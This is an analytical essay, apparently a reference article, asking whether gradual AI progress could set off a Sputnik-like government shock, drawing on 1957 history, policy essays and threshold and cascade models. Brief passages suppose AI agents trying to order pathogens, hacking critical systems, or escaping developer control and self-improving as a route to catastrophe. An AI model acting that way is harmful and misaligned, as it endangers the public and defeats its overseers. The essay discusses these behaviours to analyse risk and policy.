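# Can Gradual AI Progress Produce a Sputnik-like Shock?

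## What made Sputnik a shock in 1957

A "Sputnik moment" is an event that convinces a country that a rival has overtaken it in an important technology and sets off a national effort to catch up. The term comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. Within twelve months, the United States had founded a civilian space agency and a military research agency, and Congress had voted federal money for science teaching. Writers on AI policy ask whether artificial intelligence could cause a similar shock, in which a government abruptly concludes that AI is a grave danger or a decisive advantage and steps in. Such a shock is harder to expect from AI because it seems to advance by gradual progress, meaning small steps along a trend that an informed observer could have extrapolated.

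A Sputnik-like shock is an event with a clear date after which a government and its public sharply raise their estimate of a threat and demand state action. A crash programme is a heavily funded effort, led by the state, to reach a technical goal as fast as possible. Examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

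The historical record only partly supports the popular memory of 1957, in which Sputnik came as a complete surprise, followed by a national panic and then a race to the Moon.

### The satellite and its rocket

On the evening of the launch, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and five other nations were at a reception in the Soviet embassy in Washington. They had spent the week discussing the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of joint research for which both superpowers had promised satellites. A New York Times reporter at the reception heard the news by telephone from his bureau chief and passed it on. Launius describes the American delegate clapping for silence and congratulating his hosts in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*. The scientists then went up to the embassy roof to look for the satellite but could not see it.

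Sputnik 1 was an aluminium sphere 22 inches across. It weighed 184 pounds, circled the earth about every hour and a half, and carried a radio transmitter that beeped. The satellite was harmless, and people worried more about the rocket that launched it. As *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, explains, most of the Americans who were frightened reasoned that a rocket able to put a satellite in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. According to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*, war planners had been confident of fighting off Soviet bombers, but they did not have the same confidence about an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Sputnik's weight added to the alarm, because the first satellite in the American programme, Project Vanguard, was to weigh 3.5 pounds.

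The reasoning was half right, in that the Soviet R-7 rocket did have the range. But it was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make light instruments or small warheads. Their warheads did not fit inside the nose cone, and their guidance was too poor to hit a target reliably. According to NASA's history of its origins, the Soviet Union deployed only four R-7s as missiles and soon withdrew them. Americans could not have known this in October 1957, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the New York Times that only the "technically ignorant" could now doubt his missiles.

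### What Washington already knew

Very little of this was news to the American government. The White House had announced a satellite plan in July 1955, and the Soviets announced one shortly afterwards. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings that followed. It appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in finding that there was no intelligence failure, but the estimates the paper cites are dated documents. In December 1955 the CIA judged that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. In May the director, Allen Dulles, briefed President Eisenhower on evidence from U-2 spy planes of missile activity at Tyuratam, the range from which Sputnik later flew. That summer a Soviet scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come "in the next few months".

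Ryan and Keeley distinguish strategic warning, which is knowing that an event is likely within some period, from tactical warning, which is knowing the day. Washington had plenty of strategic warning about Sputnik, but the CIA did not know the launch date. Dulles wrote in July 1957 that the evidence on timing did not justify even a statement of probability, and a CIA report of 30 September, four days before the satellite went up, left the impression that no launch was close.

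Several officials had foreseen the reaction. In 1954 the CIA's Richard Bissell urged that the United States go first, for the prestige, and in May 1955 the National Security Council made the same case in a policy paper. Nelson Rockefeller, then an aide to Eisenhower, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower did not see it as a race, and he chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which kept the satellite apart from secret missile work and promised better science but would not be ready before 1958. The Army had a faster option. In September 1956 one of its rockets climbed to 682 miles, high enough to have released a satellite, but the Army had filled the nose cone with sand because satellites were the Navy's job.

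The Soviets tested an ICBM on 21 August 1957, and their news agency, TASS, announced it on 26 August. The news caused far less alarm than Sputnik did six weeks later, even though Americans took Sputnik as evidence of the same capability. When a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA for a briefing on the missile test, the agency could neither confirm nor deny the Soviet claim. There was only Moscow's word for the test, whereas anyone with a suitable radio could check the satellite.

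Eisenhower stayed calm, at least in public. At his news conference on 9 October, a reporter asked whether he had known that a launch was imminent. "Not imminent," he answered, though people had told him for months that the Soviets were working on one. He said the satellite itself "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). Newspapers quoted that line widely but paid less attention to the end of the same answer, where he granted that the launch proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, "and that is important". Secret U-2 photographs gave him good reason for confidence. They showed that the Soviets were at most a few months ahead in ICBM development and had made no preparations to deploy any missiles. Dulles advised him to reveal the flights, but he refused in order to protect the programme, so he had to ask the public to take his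 word.

### How the alarm grew

The uproar took several days to build, according to NASA's history. On 4 October the domestic news was about Little Rock, Arkansas, where Eisenhower had sent troops to enforce school desegregation. Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, finds that within 48 hours American papers were treating the satellite as evidence of Soviet missile superiority. Robert Hotz, editor of the defence weekly *Aviation Week*, demanded a congressional investigation. On 21 October his magazine revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile launches for two years. This alarmed readers, because they learned that the government had known about the launches and, in the magazine's telling, had done little in response.

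Politicians reacted just as quickly. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts and called for a special session of Congress. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, declared that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". Yet Russell can hardly have been surprised, because he told a journalist that same month that the CIA had kept senior members of Congress fully informed about Soviet progress, including the ability to orbit a satellite.

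Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, did the most to turn the alarm into an institution. His motives were mixed. He later wrote that the sky over his Texas ranch seemed "almost alien" on launch night. An aide told him, in a memorandum quoted in McDougall's *Shooting the Moon*, that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. Accounts differ on how quickly he took it up. One aide remembered him planning an inquiry that night. Another, George Reedy, recalled in the Space Settlement Institute's *George Reedy Interview* (1992) that he, Reedy, had set space aside until a political operative, Charles Brewton, came to Texas and made the electoral case. Johnson's hearings opened on 25 November and ran for six weeks. They produced more than 1,300 pages of testimony from 73 expert witnesses, according to NASA's *60 years ago*.

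On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog named Laika. A payload that heavy implied a rocket with ample thrust for an ICBM. Four days later the National Security Council discussed the Gaither Report, a secret study by a panel that Eisenhower had appointed in April to look at fallout shelters. The panel had gone well beyond its brief. Its members, who knew nothing of the U-2 evidence, assumed that the Soviets were already ahead in ICBMs. They warned that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable by 1959 and asked for an extra $3–5 billion a year in defence spending for five years. Someone leaked the report, and the Washington Post published a summary in December.

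The worst moment was an American failure. To restore confidence, the White House had announced a Vanguard launch and invited the press. The original schedule had called for six test flights before any serious attempt at orbit, but after two Sputniks, one of those tests became the American response. On 6 December, in front of television cameras, the rocket rose a few feet, fell back and exploded. Headline writers called it "Flopnik". The pressure eased only when the Army, which had finally received permission to try, put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958.

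### Who panicked

The opinion polls are hard to reconcile, at least for the first weeks, with the account of Launius, formerly NASA's chief historian, who describes the American mood as "hysteria" and compares the effect on public opinion to Pearl Harbor. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls in October 1958 for *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington. He noted that the New York Times gave the launch a three-row headline while the Milwaukee Sentinel ran a short item on page three, and that the Sentinel's coverage was closer to how most Americans reacted. The last two rows of the table come from American Heritage, and the others come from Michael's review.

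| When | Pollster and sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before launch | Survey Research Center, national | Half had never heard of an earth satellite |
| Before and after Sputnik 1 | Sidney Hollander Associates, Baltimore | About 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, with little change after the launch |
| After Sputnik 1 | Gallup | About half were surprised |
| After Sputnik 1 | Gallup, Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the United States to make the next big advance |
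| After Sputnik 1 | Minneapolis Star and Tribune, Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| After Sputnik 1 | Opinion Research Corporation | 13% thought the country dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, 46% at least level |
| Soon after the launch | Gallup | Half thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets |
| Early 1958 | Gallup | Over a third thought Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours |

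Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". He also described a loop in which officials mistook the volume of newspaper coverage for public feeling, then said and did things that added to the confusion. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski has since argued similarly that most Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists generated the crisis, some sincerely and some because they saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable. The defence industry and scientists hoping for grants joined in. Robert Divine, who wrote an earlier history of the episode, takes the public's anxiety more seriously. He thinks Eisenhower was right to refuse drastic measures but failed to persuade Americans that they were safe.

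The disagreement may be partly about timing. Most of Michael's figures concern the first satellite, and several come from a single city or state. The grimmest figure, on the belief that the Soviets could destroy American cities, dates from early 1958, after Sputnik 2, the Gaither leak and the Vanguard explosion. Launius later told Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* that concern did not fully develop until two months after the first launch. Eisenhower's approval in the Gallup poll fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, though Little Rock and a weak economy were also hurting him. This evidence suggests that the alarm started among politicians and editors and that a good part of the public came to share some of it, though believing the Soviets could destroy American cities falls short of hysteria.

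### What the government did

Eisenhower appointed a White House science adviser in November 1957, and three larger measures followed in 1958. Early in the year the administration created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to run high-risk military research outside the three armed services. On 29 July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, which opened on 1 October. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for school laboratories, textbooks and student loans. The defence budget rose by about $2 billion, far less than the Gaither panel had wanted for a single year.

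Much of the policy response to Sputnik was planned before the launch. According to the cabinet secretary in charge, Eisenhower's education plans had already shifted towards science and mathematics. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) quotes an official history of ARPA, according to which scientists who had pressed for reform for years had "a rather complete agenda" ready when Sputnik went up.

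The American response to Sputnik did not include a crash programme to reach the Moon. Eisenhower told his cabinet that he would like to know what was on the far side, "but I won't pay to find out this year". His successor, John F. Kennedy, set Apollo's goal of a Moon landing in 1961, after the Soviet Union had made Yuri Gagarin the first person to orbit the Earth.

### Surprise, alarm and crash programme

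The phrase "Sputnik moment" combines surprise, alarm and a crash programme. Surprise means that an event departs from what someone expected, alarm means that people sharply raise their estimate of a threat, and a crash programme is a decision about what to do. In 1957 these did not always occur together. About half the public felt surprise, and most of them felt little alarm. Senator Russell had been forewarned but was still loudly alarmed. Eisenhower had expected a satellite and thought it harmless, yet he approved new agencies under pressure from people who disagreed. The Moon programme had to wait for a different president and a second shock. Even if no informed person is surprised by AI, a government may therefore still become alarmed, and an alarmed government may still decline to launch a Manhattan Project.

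Five features of the launch help explain why it alarmed Washington when years of intelligence estimates had not. They come from a single case, so none is proven necessary, but they are things to look for in AI.

1. It was a datable event. A trend in Soviet rocketry became something that had happened on a Friday.
2. Laypeople could see it, or more often hear it. NBC broadcast the beep on launch night. By Michael's estimate only 4% of Americans had seen either Sputnik two months later, and few understood what a satellite was, but anyone could follow that the Russians had one up and the Americans did not.
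3. There was a rival to attribute it to: one hostile state, which was eager to take the credit.
4. It had an evident military meaning. The step from satellite to warhead took one sentence to explain, even if it skipped the problems of guidance and warhead size.
5. The state had an obvious remedy. Rockets were already government business, so Congress could answer with money, agencies and a satellite of its own.

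The argument that AI will never give governments a Sputnik moment amounts, for the most part, to the claim that AI lacks these features.

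## The argument from gradual progress and the replies to it

Parts of the argument that AI will never give governments a Sputnik moment appear in essays about AGI, about political "wake-up calls" and about the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew wide attention in January 2025. No single writer has set out the full argument, which has five premises.

1. AI improves in small steps, and no step gives a system suddenly different powers.
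2. Many firms in several countries make these improvements at about the same time, so no rival can unveil a long lead.
3. The improvements reach the public in commercial products, and the harms that come with them also arrive a little at a time.
4. Investors follow the trend, so AI progress is already priced in, meaning that market prices reflect the expected news and no longer move when it comes.
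5. A government sharply raises its estimate of a threat only when an event departs from what it expected.

If all five premises hold, no single event can force a government to revise its view of AI. People usually leave the premise about governments unstated, but the argument fails without it because the other four describe only technology and markets. The history of 1957 counts against that premise, since Senator Russell had known that a Soviet satellite was coming and it alarmed him anyway.

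### Who holds the premises

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to holding the premise about small steps. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked once it had exploded and affected the war at once. They argue that AGI's arrival would be neither obvious nor immediately consequential. Definitions of AGI vary so much that some commentators thought OpenAI's o3 already qualified, while others saw a marginal improvement. Its economic effects would have to wait while firms developed products, trained staff and reorganised their work, which took decades with electricity and computers.

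Much of this argument concerns the economy, but a shock does not need an economic effect. The alarm over Sputnik was about missiles. A capability demonstration is a public or private showing that an AI system can do something consequential that decision-makers did not expect. It could alarm them in the same way years before most firms had any use for the capability. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that some discontinuities might follow if AI systems could speed up AI research without limit, and they favour early warning systems for that case.

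Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no country will pull far ahead. Hundreds of thousands of technologists know how to build AI models, most of them work for private companies, and nobody can keep secrets on that scale. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones at the time, and they did not expect any lead to last.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives several reasons why harms might never add up to a shock. Near-misses rarely make national headlines. A safety test might catch a dangerous model before release, or an AI agent might try to order pathogens and fail because the seller grew suspicious. Either would look alarming in a slide presentation but change little in politics. Job losses could draw just as little attention if consulting and software firms hire slightly fewer people each year and no single month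 is bad enough to report. Even a real disaster might not be recognized as an AI disaster, because a cyberattack planned with AI looks much like one planned by skilled people, and investigators may not establish that AI was involved until politicians have moved on.

Leicht does not rule out a shock, but he warns campaigners not to count on one, partly because it might concern the wrong issue, such as a deepfake video that panics the stock market. He thinks the first shock would matter most, because parties would then take positions that would be hard to change later. One of his points weakens the argument from gradual progress. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first people to get past them may be determined and well-funded groups, so the first visible harm could be large. In a later essay, *Seductive Salience* (2026), he questions the common expectation that AI will become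 as important a political issue as the cost of living.

Huw Roberts describes a gradual alternative to a Sputnik moment in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He does not think DeepSeek's models were a Sputnik moment, because the company trained them on American chips bought before export controls applied and Western firms already knew many of its techniques. He thinks it more plausible that Chinese companies will use cheap AI throughout their economy until American policymakers come to a "slow realisation" that they chose the wrong path. But he also describes a traditional Sputnik moment, in which China makes rapid progress with a different approach to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American firms concentrate on making their existing models bigger.

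None of these writers defends the premise about prices, and Roberts gives a reason to doubt it. He writes that investors sold American technology shares after DeepSeek's release because they had not priced in how cheaply a company could train a competitive model or how strong Chinese competition had become.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would suddenly start to take AGI seriously. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, their core researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. He thought this could happen without outright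 nationalisation, and that the companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The triggers he had in mind included an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons, one that hacks critical systems on its own, and the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American laboratories.

Aschenbrenner cites the atomic bomb as a precedent, but it supports him only in part. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The government set up a committee, which gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research after months of delay. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. A full-scale effort began only in December 1941. In this account, scientists and then officials slowly became convinced,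 and a crash programme followed without any public event like Sputnik. Aschenbrenner similarly predicts that, with AI, "gradually, a consensus will form". His forecast therefore combines a sudden shock with a slow change of mind, and only the shock contradicts the argument from gradual progress.

Even an alarmed government might not want a project of this kind. Armed forces need electricity, steel and jet engines, but governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep only the last stages of weapon design secret. The United States can protect the blueprints of a stealth bomber without owning the power stations that supply the factory. If AI is a general input like electricity, which each user combines with its own data and tools, the state has little reason to take over the laboratories. The comparison with the atomic bomb would fit better if a single system could do any military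 task as soon as its developers had trained it.

### Thresholds

A threshold effect is a sudden change in outcomes when a smoothly rising quantity passes a critical level. One simple source is a task that fails if any of its steps fails. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is then *p*^20.

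| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Number of steps it can finish half the time (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

A rise in the success rate from 90% to 99% looks like a modest gain on a test of single steps, but it turns a system that nearly always fails the whole task into one that usually succeeds.

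The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a system completes each step correctly with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). When errors are rare, this number is inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can manage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) links this to growth in computing power. If computing power grows exponentially and the error rate falls as a power of it, the error rate shrinks by a constant proportion each year and the length of task the system can manage grows exponentially.

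The same formula gives a rough estimate of how sudden the change would be. The manageable length must grow about 22-fold, or about four and a half doublings, for the chance of success on a task of any fixed length to rise from 10% to 90%. Sinha and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months, which the independent evaluator METR measured on software tasks. At that pace the change takes about two and a half years, and a faster trend shortens it in proportion. This is quick for a legislature, but it leaves time for anyone measuring progress to see the change coming.

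Real systems depart from the formula, as Sinha and colleagues found with a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words with a number attached to each, then named one or a few words per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right, but even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes of their own, so long tasks were harder than a constant *p* would imply.

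Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this weakness and could complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without such reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, almost five times the 432 reached by the next best model that the researchers tested in 2025. The task is artificial, but such a large gain from a change of method and such a wide gap between competitors weaken the premise that AI always improves in small steps.

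Whether observers see a jump also depends on how they measure performance. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire abruptly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that these jumps might come from all-or-nothing scoring, since they disappeared under smoother measures. In *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand practical procedures, GPT-5.6 Sol put the steps of a procedure in exactly the right order 86.8% of the time when there were two steps and 33.1% of the time when there were nine or more. A score that gave credit for nearly correct orders fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

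The way a test is scored does not explain every jump in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure, so nearly identical training runs can produce quite different abilities. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right way to judge a threat, because an intruder who completes only 19 of the 20 steps needed to shut down a power grid still fails. At a success rate of 36%, about two in three attempts fail, and Leicht expects nobody to notice these near-misses.

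A steady rise in skill can also reverse the outcome of a contest between rivals. On the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players, someone rated 250 points below an opponent can expect to score about 19%, and someone rated 250 points above can expect about 81%. A program that gained 50 points every year would go from 250 points below a grandmaster to 250 points above in a decade, and the grandmaster would go from winning comfortably to losing.

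Feedback produces much sharper thresholds. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium releases 0.99 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If each releases 1.01, the million becomes about 21 billion. Adding a little uranium is enough to move from the first case to the second, even though the physics of each collision stays the same. In AI, such feedback would most likely come from systems that do AI research. The supplement also cites the human brain as evidence that intelligence itself has a threshold, because it is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but similar in structure. This is a single case from evolution, and the supplement acknowledges that nobody knows how far AI is from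 any such threshold.

Some people expect sudden danger from gradual progress because an AI system might need several abilities before it could do catastrophic harm. If it needed to be able to escape its developer's control, persuade people, design a virus and improve its own software, the danger would appear only when it gained the last of these abilities. One objection is that the abilities will probably arrive at different times, so researchers can study each one while it is still harmless on its own. The usual reply is that a delay in one ability gives the others time to improve, so the danger increases more when the last one arrives.

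A threshold causes alarm only if the outcome that crosses it matters to a government, someone tries the task where officials can see the result, and those officials had been watching results rather than the underlying reliability. Reliability itself doesn't have to jump, so the premise about small steps can survive in a weaker form, as a claim about reliability. But thresholds undermine the inference that smooth improvement has smooth consequences.

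### Beliefs that lag behind the facts

Surprise depends on the gap between what a person believes and what is true, so gradual progress can still shock someone who has not followed it. Suppose the length of task that AI can manage doubles every seven months, and two officials watch the same demonstration. The official who last checked seven months ago underestimates that length by a factor of two, while the one who last checked 28 months ago underestimates it by a factor of sixteen. If AI was 90% reliable on each step of a task 28 months ago, it is about 99.3% reliable now. The second official remembers a system that completed a 20-step task about one time in eight and now sees one that completes it about seven times in eight.

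Aschenbrenner's other precedent, the start of the Covid pandemic, fits this mechanism well. He recalls that in late February and early March 2020, as infections grew exponentially, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than 10% of national income. But people corrected their mistaken beliefs about the virus because it made people ill, while AI can improve for years without anyone in government having to notice.

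AI progress has already surprised people who could have seen it coming. When AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it came as a shock, although *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that researchers could afterwards plot the steady improvement that led up to it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the reaction to DeepSeek by saying that analysts had not realised how fast AI capabilities spread between countries, so they did not expect a Chinese newcomer to catch up so soon. Their explanation is a problem for the argument from gradual progress, because one of the argument's premises, that many firms advance together, is what surprised people.

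People's expectations of AI can also fall suddenly. AI as Normal Technology reported a surge of interest in its founding essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently from readers disappointed by the model. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange and asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product release could change their minds about where AI was heading. Their complaint supports the idea that many people update their beliefs rarely and then all at once.

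Lagging beliefs can end in a shock only if the people who matter underestimate AI and something forces them to compare their beliefs with the facts. The second condition is harder to meet. Nothing forces that comparison in Leicht's example of firms that hire slightly fewer people every year, and officials may catch up slowly in the way Roberts describes. A well-briefed official may not be underestimating AI at all. This mechanism is compatible with steady progress in many firms at once, but it conflicts with the assumption that people keep up with AI because they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has little reason to know what the same model can do to a bank's computers.

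### Cascades

Alarm can also spread because people react to one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

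Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody will be the second rioter, so the riot ends. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. If *r* is the share of people already acting, the share who act at the next moment is *F*(*r*), the share whose thresholds are at or below *r*. The process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*.

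Granovetter meant the model to cover many decisions besides rioting, including strikes, voting and the spread of rumours. It could also apply to members of Congress, officials and editors who worry about AI in private but do not want to be the first to say so. Aschenbrenner recalls that until 2023 AGI was a fringe topic that people hesitated to be associated with. In such a group, a minor event that persuades one more person to speak can lead everyone else to speak too, so the alarm can be out of proportion to the event. Leicht sees the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model as a self-reinforcing media response to a "fairly marginal technical event". Donald Michael saw a similar loop between newspapers and officials after Sputnik.

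A cascade can also fail when almost everyone wants it to succeed. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the example of a group in which everybody would join as soon as one other person did, but no one joins because no one will go first. Widespread worry about AI among officials may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a government will act.

Macy and Evtushenko also found the model less fragile than it looks. They simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds clustered around 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people acted at random in about 3% of decisions on average, everyone joined within 25 rounds, because those who joined at random filled gaps in the chain. Groups of 10 remained unpredictable. If the result carries over to politics, a large,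 worried legislature will probably become alarmed eventually, whichever event comes first, while a small circle of advisers may or may not.

Cascade models are better at explaining surprises than predicting them. Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's original article did not test the model against data, and an outsider can rarely measure thresholds in advance. After cascade theories became a popular explanation for the Arab Spring uprisings, Slee (2012) criticised them in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*. A cascade of alarm about AI can happen only if people in and around government are already worried, care about what their colleagues do, and have thresholds with no gap wide enough to stop the cascade. If those conditions hold, a government could become alarmed even if AI were improving smoothly and publicly at many firms and share prices already reflected every advance. A cascade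 contradicts only the premise that governments need an unexpected event before they become alarmed.

### Whether a shock would speed up the race

Sputnik made the United States build faster, but many people who hope for an AI shock want it to persuade governments and companies to slow down. They expect a warning shot to do this. A warning shot is a limited event that reveals a larger danger before it arrives in full. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model of two rivals racing to deploy AGI to argue that a warning shot would change little by itself.

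In the model, deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe, and the rivals divide a prize worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − *π* it is unsafe, and each rival loses *D* in the resulting catastrophe.

- The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower's expected payoff is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Each player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however terrible the catastrophe would be.

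An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, and the winner takes everything. A warning shot then convinces both players that the loss from a catastrophe would be 200 rather than 100.

| Prize needed before... | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| a player deploys to beat its rival | 12.5 | 12.5 |
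| deployment has a positive expected value for that player | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| deployment has a positive expected value for both players together | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| a player deploys if it thinks its rival's AGI would be safe with probability only 0.75 | 6.25 | 0 |

The warning shot does not delay deployment, and it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of prizes for which a player deploys despite expecting a loss. If each player trusts its own safety work slightly more than its rival's, the warning shot speeds up the race, because letting the rival go first looks more dangerous.

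These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. In Tan's model, the warning shot changes only the players' estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. A real accident might also convince them that their own systems are less safe than they had thought. With the same numbers, a fall in *π* from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the prize at which a player deploys, from 12.5 to 25. Tan also contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the players in the RAND model choose before a race has started.

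The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything matters even more, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject it. If know-how spreads within months, the loser keeps a substantial share of the prize. With the numbers above, a 40% share for the loser would be enough to make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together, and with an equal split neither would have any reason to rush. The premise that many firms and countries advance together therefore makes a Sputnik-like shock less likely and also weakens the pressure to respond to one by racing.

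Tan does allow that a severe enough warning shot could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require developers to post a large deposit, forfeited if they deployed AGI without independent safety certification, or they could agree in advance to share the proceeds. Full deterrence in the model requires a deposit of twice what each player would lose in the catastrophe. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help. Inspections would calm the early part of the race but could set off a sprint near the end if one side learned that the other was about to succeed. The show notes for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a 2026 interview with Leicht, similarly distinguish a pause in AI development, which would not work, from a coordinated slowdown, which might.

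A shock also leaves a government with choices that Tan's players lack, since they decide only when to deploy. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found security flaws in widely used software, the Federal Reserve chair and the Treasury secretary urgently gathered bank leaders to discuss the risk to financial stability, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch*. Banks can repair their software whether or not anyone speeds up work on the next model.

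## Capability measurements: how smooth progress has been and who could see it

The argument from gradual progress assumes that AI improves in small steps. No single benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) can settle whether it does. Early models fail nearly every problem and later ones solve nearly all of them, so the score is informative only in between. Measuring progress over several years therefore requires combining many benchmarks.

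### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI maintains a combined record, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its index value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a table of test results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The method doesn't use release dates, so any smoothness over time comes from the models' results. An index value means nothing alone, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains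 that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The best score rose in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, to June 2026. Thirteen models set records in that period. The median gain between records was about 2 points, and the largest was 6, from o1-mini to o1. The table compares some well-known models with the trend, which Epoch fitted to record-setting models only and extended to the end of 2026. The last two scores come from Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

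| Model | Date | Index score | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.3 | −2.6 |
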